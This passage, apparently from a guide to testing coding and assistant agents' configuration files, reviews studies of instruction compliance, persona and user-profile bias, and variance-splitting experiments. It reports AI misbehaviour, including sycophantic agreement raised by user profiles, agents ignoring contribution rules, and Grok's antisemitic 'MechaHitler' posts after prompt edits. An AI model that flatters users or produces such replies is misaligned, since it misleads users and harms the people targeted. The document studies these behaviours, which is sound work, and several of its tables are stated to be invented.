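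Agents followed the average instruction 59.8 per cent of the time, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4 per cent of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3 per cent in none. Many instructions had only one or two relevant commits, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely, but Voria and colleagues found that 86 per cent of instructions with at least five commits were also always or never followed. If every instruction had an independent 60 per cent chance of being followed each time, the figure for instructions with five commits would be only about 9 per cent (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09), so small samples can't be the main reason. An owner who finds that the agent follows three rules therefore has little reason to assume that it follows a fourth.

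The figures for "never" are stronger evidence about the file than the figures for "always". If an agent never does what a line calls for, the line has failed, but an agent that always does it may have done so without the line. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they have no runs without the instruction. The "never" figures are also uncertain, because only 71 per cent of the checking programs they inspected by hand were correct. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, which would make a compliant agent look disobedient.

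These results don't fit neatly with the idea that steps work and advice doesn't. Instructions about the development process, such as how to format commit messages or manage branches, are often concrete steps, yet they had one of the lowest average compliance rates, 34 per cent. (The gap between these and other categories was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out instructions with fewer than three relevant commits.)

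Other software can also make an agent's output comply with an instruction. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) examined the files of 100 popular projects and found that 62 contained rules that automatic tools such as code formatters already enforced. If the file contains "indent with two spaces" and a formatter fixes the indentation before each commit, the finished code will comply whatever the model wrote. As with the Moltbook server problem, the remedy is to look at what the agent tried to do before the tool intervened.

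They also found that 42 per cent of the files were too long by their criterion. They measured how common these faults are, but not how much harm the faults do. Anthropic warns that agents follow instructions less reliably when files are long. Gloaguen and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on their results, but they mainly measured whether agents solved the task, so both claims could be right.

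Some instructions have no effect because the agent never opens the file. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on projects with policies about AI-written contributions. Agents sometimes followed rules that added a step. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, for example, disclosed its involvement in 37 per cent of cases and carried out a required verification in 42 per cent. No agent working unaided followed a rule to refuse the task or hand it over to a person. However, agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, and 242 of the 248 violations happened in runs where they never opened it. In most cases the rule wasn't in the effective context, so the agent did not decide to disregard it, and the violations don't show that agents find restraint harder than extra work. Agents failed to hand over the task in every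 condition of the experiment, though, so opening the file may not be enough for that rule. The samples were also small, and a result of zero out of nine, for instance, is compatible with a true rate of up to 34 per cent.

### Rewriting a vague value as a step

Suppose the owner of the translation bureau in the earlier example writes "Be considerate towards clients" in SOUL.md, and the agent still sends payment reminders to clients who have just asked for more time. The line may have had no effect, or the model may treat a polite reminder as considerate. It's hard to say what would break the instruction.

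Voria and colleagues recommend one concrete behaviour per rule, in the imperative, without qualifiers such as "when appropriate". Following that advice, the owner could add this to AGENTS.md:

*Before you send a payment reminder, search the inbox for messages from that client in the last 14 days. If the client has asked for more time, do not send the reminder. Send me the client's name and the date of the request instead.*

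This version specifies when the rule applies, which tool to use and what to do with the result. If the agent follows it, the search appears in the log of tool calls. The owner can test it on 40 saved inboxes, each with one overdue invoice. In half of them, the client has asked for more time. The agent handles each inbox once with the old AGENTS.md and once with the new one, with email set to record messages instead of delivering them. The results here are invented.

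| Observation | Old file | New file |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched for the client's messages first | 6 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| The client had asked for more time, and the agent held the reminder back | 7 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| The client had not asked, and the agent sent the reminder | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the step took effect, since the agent now searches first and acts on what it finds. The third row suggests that the new file didn't merely make the agent reluctant to write to anyone. If it had, the second row would look just as good, but the third would have dropped too.

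If searches had risen but the agent had still sent the reminders, it would have been following the first sentence but not the second. If the agent had already held back 18 of 20 reminders with the old file, the new step would have had a high compliance rate but almost no effect. If neither of the first two rows had changed, the owner would have needed to check the captured prompt for the new lines before blaming the model, because OpenClaw might have cut the part of AGENTS.md that contained them.

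The step covers only the situation that the owner foresaw. If a client writes that her business partner has died but doesn't ask for more time, the step would let the reminder go out, whereas "Be considerate towards clients" might stop it. The owner may want to keep both lines, but to test whether the vague one has any effect, the owner would need a separate set of inboxes with cases that the step doesn't cover.

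## Test whether descriptions of role, values and user bias the agent

The owner of the translation bureau could test a rule about reminders by checking whether the agent followed it. Lines such as "You are the bureau's credit controller" or "The owner built this firm from nothing" may also change what the agent decides, but they are harder to test because they don't call for any particular action.

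Bias here means a tilt in judgement, relative to a stated reference, that persists across many cases and repeated runs. The reference has to be stated because the same agent can seem more or less biased depending on the reference. Suppose an agent gives its owner's business plans an average score of 75 out of 100. It gives the same plans 70 when its files don't identify the author, and a panel of bankers gives them 60. Relative to the agent's default behaviour, the file adds 5 points. Relative to the bankers, the agent is 15 points too generous, and 10 of those points would remain if the owner deleted the file.

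Operators sometimes bias an agent on purpose, as when a publisher writes "Favour first-time authors" in SOUL.md. In other cases, the bias is a side effect, as when "Be supportive" makes an agent's comments kinder, as the operator intended, but also raises the grades it gives. The people affected by a bias may also not know that someone introduced it. In May 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok repeated such views in public, where they appeared to be the chatbot's opinion rather than an employee's.

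Hidden steering may be deliberate or accidental. An experiment can measure how much a line biases the agent, but it can't show what the line's author intended or who could read it, so an investigator needs to establish those separately.

### Role

A role description can affect decisions it doesn't cover, because the model's output depends on everything in its context. Suppose a client of the translation bureau writes "We'll sort this out soon," and the agent's role description contains nothing about reminders. An agent described as a credit controller may treat the message as stalling and send a reminder, while one described as a client liaison may treat it as a promise and wait.

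Telling an agent who made it might be enough to bias it. When users asked Grok 4 about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that it didn't do this when asked about the best type of mango, and that its system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. In a statement Willison quotes, xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but knew xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. The model could have learned who made it from the prompt or in training, so the prompt may not have caused the searches.

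Asking an agent whether its role biases it is a poor test. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which models assigned a persona openly rejected stereotypes but made reasoning errors that reflected them. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which personas biased models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning, the human habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's side.

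It is also hard to change a role without changing other traits. A model told "You are a retired judge" may also assume an age, a social class and political views. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), which varied six dimensions of persona in moral dilemmas, criticizes most earlier experiments for varying one trait without controlling the others.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of the user, but its experiment may be just as informative about roles. It compared demographic information in the system prompt with the same information in the user's message, using 50 groups and six models from 2024. Each model wrote 200 words about every group for every audience, such as a description of centrists for a socialist or for a Christian. A classifier then scored how negative each description was.

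The researchers defined the bias for a described group as the highest negativity score across audiences minus the lowest, then averaged this over the 50 groups. If the highest score for the description of centrists was 0.7 and the lowest was 0.2, the bias for centrists would be 0.5. The table shows how much larger the average was when the audience appeared in the system prompt.

| Model | System prompt minus user message |
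|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help maintain economic inequality. It described centrists neutrally when the same information was in the user's own message instead.

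The effect also reached decisions unrelated to demographics. In 40 scenarios, the models ranked four cases by priority, such as candidates for an organ transplant. The demographic detail described the person asking, not the candidates. When the system prompt described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D and answered in an imitation of dialect. When the user's message contained this detail, the order was A, B, C, D. Neumann and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Those two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of cases, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. In all six models except Claude 3.5 Haiku, putting the detail in the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than putting it in the user's message.

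However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message contained only "I am" and the group. The system prompt identified the user's group and instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model could reasonably take that as an instruction to adopt the user's viewpoint. A few answers even began with phrases like "As someone living with a chronic condition", which suggests the model had mistaken the user's identity for its own.

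Position may well matter, since developers train models to give system prompts more authority than user messages, but this experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of the extra instruction. A cleaner test would put the exact same sentence in the system prompt and in the user message. The experiment also had no condition that added an irrelevant fact about the user, so it is unclear how much any small change to the prompt would have moved the rankings.

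### Values

A value in a configuration file can affect decisions the file doesn't mention, because the model has to work out what the value requires. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence), but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An operator who writes "Value social harmony" in SOUL.md may not intend the agent to avoid such corrections.

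The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that applied these criteria. For each of 20 values, they trained one version with criteria that emphasised the value and another with criteria that favoured its opposite. The versions trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.93 per cent for those trained to favour the opposites. The gap had the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked them because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they tested 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. The three-point gap also came from training, so it doesn't show how much the same words would change an agent's behaviour if they were in a configuration file.

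The New York Times tested value statements in a prompt more directly. According to The Decoder, it put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, with system prompts that xAI had used at different times in 2025. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, which called for "politically incorrect" answers, it answered that the left had been.

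By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Averaging all 41 answers into one political score would have hidden part of this, because opposite shifts cancel out. The rightward shift was probably intended, since Musk had publicly complained about Grok's answers and promised to fix them, while the leftward shift looks more like a side effect.

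A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of particular lines, because successive prompts differed in more than one way.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI published an explanation late on 11 July, which *Groks instructies* reposts unofficially. xAI attributed the replies to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The company disabled Grok on X at 3.13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update.

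The repost lists eleven appended instructions, and xAI blamed three of them:

- a line about speaking bluntly, even if this offended politically correct people
- an instruction to pick up a post's "tone, context and language" and mirror them in the reply
- an instruction to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating what was already in the post

The last two came under the heading "Formatting". A chatbot that reflects the tone of an extremist thread may produce extremist replies, even though neither instruction expresses a political view. xAI says the lines led Grok to put engagement and consistency with earlier posts ahead of its core values. They would probably have been harmless in a thread about gardening, so testing the prompt only on ordinary posts could have missed the problem.

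xAI wrote that it had identified the lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation here would mean running Grok on the same posts with one line removed and everything else unchanged. That is a good method, but the statement gives no number of runs and no rates of bad replies with and without each line. It also leaves open whether any of the three would have been enough alone. After deleting the whole appended set, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the replies, to check that the problem had gone.

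Outsiders could verify little of this. The replies had been public, but Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Before the statement appeared, he had guessed from the published prompt that two other lines were responsible. One was an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had added this instruction over the 4 July weekend. Willison's guess was sensible, but if xAI's account is right, Grok had received a different prompt from the published one.

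xAI removed that permission from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, too. Observers therefore can't use the end of the bad replies to decide between the appended lines and the published one. Someone with access to the model could run the three lines on saved threads and see whether similar replies result. This would show that the lines can have such an effect, but not that they were in the prompt on 8 July.

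xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model and noted that no other service using its models was affected. But those services presumably lacked both the appended lines and the hostile threads that Grok encountered on X. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt, because a small prompt change couldn't push other models into Nazism. xAI and Bicking could both be partly right, since the lines may have triggered the replies in a model whose training had left it unusually susceptible to them.

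### The user

A description of the user gives the model something to agree with. If USER.md contains "She is proud of her plain style", the agent may be less likely to point out that a letter is too blunt for its recipient.

The strongest evidence comes from another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from particular fictional users, and labelled beforehand whether each user's claim deserved agreement. Fourteen models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same messages with different text in their context. An AI grader counted a response as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The grader's verdicts matched human verdicts in about 92 per cent of the examples the researchers checked.

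| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user in question | +6.97 |
| That profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| That profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a fictional user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
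| Long conversation about science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

The control with a different user's profile shows that adding any profile isn't enough, and that its content has to fit the person making the claim. The effect was also smaller when about 32,000 tokens separated the profile from the message, so an OpenClaw agent might be more sensitive to USER.md at the start of a session than after hours of conversation. However, the experiment didn't test an agent with tools. It was a stress test with fictional users and provocative messages, and the researchers don't offer the figures as rates for everyday use.

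*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to point the other way. In 57.8 per cent of its cases of sycophancy, at least three-quarters of the personas triggered it on the same question, and only 5.5 per cent of cases were specific to a few profiles. The results may be compatible if the models would have agreed with the user on many of those questions without a profile. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, for example, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across models. An owner whose agent flatters her would need to see how it behaves without USER.md before blaming the file.

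Stored memories can have a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with the user, though not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was poor at building profiles from conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, also covers cases where the assistant confirms a memory that isn't in its store. An agent that then saved the false memory to MEMORY.md would carry it into later sessions.

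The wording of a profile also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. In Neumann and colleagues' ranking task, listing the user's tastes, habits and values generally moved the rankings further from the baseline than naming the group did. A USER.md file with no explicit group label can therefore still bias the agent.

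### Changing one fact in USER.md

An owner can test for this kind of bias by running the agent on the same task with two versions of USER.md that differ in one fact.

1. Choose a fact that shouldn't affect the decision, and write down the decision and the reference before running anything. Who wrote a proposal shouldn't affect its grade, though it might properly affect how much background the agent explains.
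2. Make two copies of the file that differ only in that fact, with sentences of similar length and style.
3. Fix the model version, task message, evidence, tools and every other file. Start each run from the same saved state, so that the agent can't read its earlier grade in its memory.
4. Compare the captured prompts to confirm that the intended difference reached the model and that nothing else changed.
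5. Repeat both versions on several different cases, alternating between them in case the provider changes something during the test.
6. Subtract one result from the other within each case, then average the differences.
7. Repeat the test with another wording of the fact, and with an irrelevant edit of the same length.

Suppose an agent grades grant proposals out of 100 against a written rubric, with a pass mark of 70. One version of USER.md contains "The user wrote the proposal in proposal.md." The other contains "A stranger wrote the proposal in proposal.md." The proposals contain no names. The owner runs each version ten times on each of eight proposals, for a total of 160 runs. These average grades are invented.

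| Proposal | User's work | Stranger's work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 72 | 6 |
| B | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| C | 84 | 82 | 2 |
| D | 71 | 64 | 7 |
| E | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| F | 73 | 68 | 5 |
| G | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| H | 69 | 65 | 4 |
| Average | 73.6 | 69.6 | 4.0 |

The eight differences have a standard deviation of 2.27. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 0.80, and multiplying that by 2.36, the t value for eight pairs, gives a margin of 1.9. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 2.1 to 5.9 points. The calculation uses the eight differences instead of the 160 grades because ten runs on one proposal provide little information about how the agent would treat other proposals.

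The four-point difference matters because proposals D and F pass on average when presented as the user's work and fail when presented as a stranger's. Authorship made no difference for proposal G, perhaps because there was little to criticise. An owner who had tested only proposal G would have found no bias.

To find out whether the agent is generous to its user or hard on strangers, the owner also needs runs with the authorship line removed. If those average 70.0, close to the stranger's 69.6, most of the difference comes from generosity to the user. To learn whether 70 is too high, she would need an outside reference, such as grades from people who don't know the authors.

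A detailed rubric and direct access to the proposal may not protect the agent from this bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the underlying evidence. The agent's written reasons can't be relied on to reveal the bias, because they may discuss only the budget and the timetable even when the authorship line has raised the grade.

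If the prompts differed only in the authorship line, and the difference in grades is too large and consistent to be chance, then changing the line changed the grades. This holds whatever the model's dispositions are, since the same model produced both sets of grades. But the size of the difference may depend on the model. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. An owner who switches models will have to rerun the test, even if USER.md stays the same.

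## Swap files and models to measure how much each explains

The test with two versions of USER.md used only one model, so its result might not hold for others. A factorial swap addresses this by running every chosen file with every chosen model. It separates the average effect of the files from the average effect of the models. It also measures the interaction effect, which is the part of an outcome that depends on the particular pairing of file and model.

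### Two files and two models

Suppose the owner of the translation bureau wants to know why her agent sends so many payment reminders. She writes two versions of SOUL.md. File 1 describes the agent as a client liaison and file 2 as a credit controller. She runs each file with both model A and model B on saved inboxes in which a client with an overdue invoice has written "We'll sort this out soon." The table gives the share of runs in which the agent sent a reminder. The numbers are invented.

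| | File 1 | File 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

As in the USER.md test, everything else has to stay the same, and both models should start with the same blank or hand-written MEMORY.md. OpenClaw adds guidance for some model families. Unless the owner removes that guidance, the calculation will include its effect in the model's.

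The effect of a file is its average minus the overall average of 0.5, which gives −0.25 for file 1 and +0.25 for file 2. In the same way, the effect of model A is −0.1 and that of model B is +0.1. If nothing else mattered, model A with file 1 would send a reminder in 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.15 of runs. The actual figure is 0.2, and the remaining 0.05 is the interaction effect. In symbols, the rate y for model m with file f is

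y(m, f) = μ + M(m) + F(f) + I(m, f)

where μ is the overall average and M, F and I are the effects of the model, the file and the pairing.

The variance is the average squared distance from the overall average. The four rates differ from the average of 0.5 by −0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, so the variance is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16)/4 = 0.075. Because the owner ran each file equally often with each model, the variance splits exactly into three parts.

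| Source | Size of effect | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 83% |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 13% |
| Interaction | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3% |

An interaction that accounts for 3 per cent of the variation can still matter, because the shares are calculated from squared effects, which makes small effects look smaller than they are. Changing from file 1 to file 2 adds 40 reminders per hundred runs with model A and 60 with model B, so the file's effect is 50 per cent larger with model B.

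The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. File 2 triples the rate of reminders with both models, from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.9. If the owner analysed the logarithms of the rates, which turn equal ratios into equal differences, the interaction would disappear and the file would explain 88 per cent of the variance. The original scale is more useful to an owner who worries about the number of annoyed clients.

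### The shares depend on the chosen set

Now suppose the owner replaces the credit controller file with a milder one, "You look after the bureau's accounts", and the rates for file 2 become 0.3 with model A and 0.5 with model B. The two files now average 0.25 and 0.4, and so do the two models. File and model therefore each explain 47 per cent of the variance, and the interaction explains 5 per cent.

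Neither model changed, but the model's share of the variance rose from 13 to 47 per cent because the files' contribution fell much further than the model's. The model's contribution fell from 0.01 to about 0.0056 because the two models respond more similarly to the milder file.

The shares therefore describe the files and models tested, not the agent's nature. An experimenter can raise the file's share by writing more extreme files, or the model's share by choosing less similar models, without intending to mislead anyone. A useful test set contains the files and models the operator is choosing between, and a published share means little without a list of both.

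The share of 83 per cent describes how the average rates differ across the four pairings, not how much the file contributed to any particular reminder.

### Noise between identical runs

An agent with the same file, model and inbox may send a reminder in one run and not in the next. The rates above don't show this, because each is an average over many runs. If an agent sends a reminder with probability p, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). The four pairings in the first table have variances of 0.16, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, which average 0.175. The variance between the pairings was only 0.075, so most of the variation in single runs is noise.

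| Source | Share of variance in average rates | Share of variance in single runs |
|---|---|---|
| File | 83% | 25% |
| Model | 13% | 4% |
| Interaction | 3% | 1% |
| Noise | none | 70% |

Both columns correctly describe the same experiment. A claim that a persona explains 80 per cent of the variance may therefore be compatible with a claim that it explains 25 per cent, if one is about averages and the other about single runs.

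Too few runs also make the estimates noisy. With five runs per pairing, the owner could detect the file's effect of 0.25, but she couldn't distinguish the interaction effect of 0.05 from zero because its standard error is about 0.09. She would need about a hundred runs per pairing to bring the standard error down to 0.02. With only one run per pairing, she couldn't separate the interaction from noise, because a surprising result might come from the pairing or from chance.

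Real agents can be very noisy. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. Most tasks required the agent to find and run a published specialist model. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the handling of the agent's reasoning, the instructions to check its answer, the time limit and the size of the underlying model, for a total of 432 configurations. They ran each configuration five times on each task, or 8,640 runs in all.

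They then calculated how much of the variance in scores came from differences between configurations:

share between configurations = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(within) is the variance among repeated runs of one configuration. The result was 46 per cent, so noise made up about 54 per cent of the variance. These figures cover three of the tasks and only genuine attempts, meaning runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Among all completed runs, noise made up about 61 per cent.

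Averaging repeated runs divides the noise variance by the number of runs. If noise makes up 54 per cent of the variance in single scores, it makes up about 19 per cent of the variance in averages of five runs and about 6 per cent in averages of twenty. The experiment didn't vary personas, so 54 per cent isn't an estimate for a swap of SOUL.md files, but it is still a good reason not to judge a file by one run.

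The noise also differed between configurations. Agents given a full recipe for the galaxy task reproduced the reference score in every completed run, while agents given less information were much less consistent. An owner therefore can't measure the noise in one pairing and assume it applies to the rest.

About 19 per cent of the runs ended without a score because the agent ran out of time. Excluding such runs can bias a comparison if some configurations time out more often than others. A persona that calls for restraint would create the same problem, because an agent that often stays silent leaves few messages to measure, so it is safer to count silence as an outcome.

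Wiedmann and colleagues also found interactions that average effects would have hidden. A longer time limit raised scores for agents with the largest model but lowered them for agents with the two smaller ones, perhaps because the extra time let them submit more poor attempts. The information in the prompt mattered most with the original models, but in separate runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than the information.

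The choice of settings also affected these rankings. Information ranged from nothing to a complete recipe, so it unsurprisingly had the largest effect. Instructions to check the answer had the smallest effect on scores, but when the researchers gave agents a tool that scored their answers, scores rose on every task. A test limited to prompt text would have made checking look almost irrelevant.

### EigenBench's split between persona and model

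*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) paired each of five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) with each of five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). Each of the 25 pairings answered prompts and judged which of two answers by other pairings better fitted a written description of universal kindness. The researchers combined these judgments into a "trust score" for each pairing, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the empathetic persona scored highest.

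They report that the persona explained 79 per cent of the variance in these scores and the model 21 per cent. The two figures add up to 100, which leaves no room for an interaction. The reason is the formula they used:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | m)] + Var(E[T | m])

T is the trust score and m is the model. The last term is the variance of the models' average scores, which is the model's share. The term before it is the variance among one model's scores under different personas, averaged over the models. Chang and colleagues attribute all of this second variance to the persona, although it also includes the interaction between persona and model.

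In the payment reminder example, model A's rates of 0.2 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.04, and model B's rates of 0.3 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.09. The average is 0.065, which is the file's 0.0625 plus the interaction's 0.0025, so the file's share under EigenBench's formula would be 87 per cent instead of 83. If the owner grouped the results by file instead of by model, the interaction would be added to the model's share, raising it from 13 to 17 per cent.

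In EigenBench, the persona and its interaction with the model together explain 79 per cent of the variance in scores, a figure that also includes most of any random error. The persona's own share is unknown, but anyone with the 25 scores could isolate it by averaging the five scores for each persona and taking the variance of those averages.

The model's 21 per cent doesn't have this problem, and Chang and colleagues take it as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That interpretation is uncertain, because a single persona can make the models' averages differ. Suppose one model scores 0.5 under all five personas, and another scores 0.5 under four of them and 1.0 under the fifth. The formula attributes 11 per cent of the variance to the model, even though the two models' scores differ under only one persona. To establish that a disposition persists, one would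 need to show that the models keep roughly the same order under each persona.

The measured outcome also favoured the persona, because an instruction to be empathetic is close to an instruction to score well on kindness, and a neutral persona includes no such instruction. If the same 25 pairings had been tested on arithmetic, the model might well have explained more than the persona did.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

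The comparison of post lengths in four models came from a larger experiment at Columbia University. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions per agent. The control agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the default files. Four agents had a different SOUL.md, four had a different model, and four had extra rules at the end of AGENTS.md. The table gives each group's range in mean words per post or comment, with the control agent (92 words) included in every group.

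| What differed | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 9 (Oracle) | 261 (Explainer) |
| Model | 92 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 216 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| AGENTS.md | 66 (Drifter) | 93 (Ghost) |

The experiment shows that a personality file (SOUL.md) can have a very large effect on length. Its comparison of files with models is much weaker, so it gives less support to the researchers' claim that the file is the dominant influence on behaviour.

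Oracle was terse because of its file, which contains the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and sets a pace of one post or comment per long session. Explainer's file has instructions to give complete answers and to use headers or numbered steps in long responses. Without these two agents, the SOUL.md group ranges only from 84 to 122 words, a much smaller range than across models. As with the milder credit controller file, the result depends on how extreme the files are, and here two extreme personas determine which factor appears to matter more.

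Asking for brevity didn't always work, however. Two of the AGENTS.md agents, Sentinel and Ghost, had a rule to prefer short responses. They averaged 85 and 93 words, while the two agents without that rule averaged 89 and 66. The rule may have been too weak to matter, or other differences between the agents may have hidden its effect.

Oracle's file also forbade questions, and Oracle asked none. The agent with GPT 5.4 asked none either, although the default SOUL.md doesn't forbid them.

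Wilson and colleagues ran all the special personas on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested the other four models only with the default persona. Their results therefore don't show whether Oracle would also have written nine words with Claude Opus 4.7, or whether Explainer would have written far less with GPT 5.4. The researchers suggest an experiment that crosses files with models as future work. Until someone runs one, the three ranges can't be converted into shares of variance, because they come from separate comparisons with one control agent.

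The trigger messages differed as well. The software told the control agent and the SOUL.md group to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the model group to engage "with the platform", and the AGENTS.md group to engage according to their operational rules. Oracle and Explainer received the same message, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. But the message mentioned the file under test, which may have increased the file's effect.

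Comparisons with the control agent are less reliable. Its posts contained about 11 contrasting phrases, such as "however" or "I disagree", per hundred sentences, compared with 5 to 7 for the four AGENTS.md agents. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the default AGENTS.md makes agents more assertive. The trigger message could also explain the difference, since it directed the control agent to a personality file that contains "Have opinions".

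The 400 sessions were not independent tests, because each condition had only one agent. OpenClaw kept one continuous session for each agent, so an early argument about philosophy could influence what the agent read and wrote for days. Two agents with the same files and model might have ended the week with quite different averages. Nobody ran such a pair, so we don't know how much the averages vary by chance.

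The AGENTS.md group shows why this matters. Its four agents formed a small factorial experiment, with high or low autonomy and with or without memory. The number of Moltbook communities in which each agent took part was:

| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | 8 (Maverick) | 5 (Drifter) |
| Low autonomy | 4 (Sentinel) | 11 (Ghost) |

The earlier calculation attributes 3 per cent of the variance in these numbers to autonomy, 13 per cent to memory and 83 per cent to their interaction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost explored widely because an agent without memory can't form an attachment to particular communities. But Drifter had no memory either, and it visited fewer communities than Maverick. Removing memory may have opposite effects on cautious and autonomous agents, or Ghost may have come across more communities that week by chance. Running several copies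 of each agent would help to decide between these explanations.

One of the paper's conclusions also conflicts with its own data. The control agent took part in eight communities, while the agents with other models took part in six, five, one and one. The researchers attribute the control agent's broader participation to the default configuration, not its model. But all five agents had the same configuration files, so the difference must come from the model, the trigger message or chance.

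### Simulated networks at Carnegie Mellon

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, reached nearly the opposite result. They ran 214 simulations of social networks with 20, 30 or 40 agents, using five open-weight models of about 20 to 32 billion parameters. Each network ran on two, three or four of these models. Each agent's system prompt contained the name, biography and up to five old posts of a real Moltbook agent. They rotated the models among these personas from run to run, so the same persona ran on different models. The Columbia experiment lacked this crossing of personas and models.

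Their main outcome was the number of comments an agent received for each post it wrote. On average, a persona received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, and 8.9 when it ran on Mistral's Magistral-Small. The next table shows how much of the variance the model and the persona each explained. For the last two columns, the researchers used part of the data to predict the rest.

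| Models in the network | Model | Persona | Model, on new data | Persona, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 2.5% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 31.6% | −7.0% |

The columns for new data are a useful check because there were 43 personas and only five models. A calculation with 43 categories can fit many chance patterns and make the persona look more important than it is. A negative value means that predictions based on the persona were worse than always predicting the average. On new data, the model's lead disappears when there are two models per network and grows when there are four.

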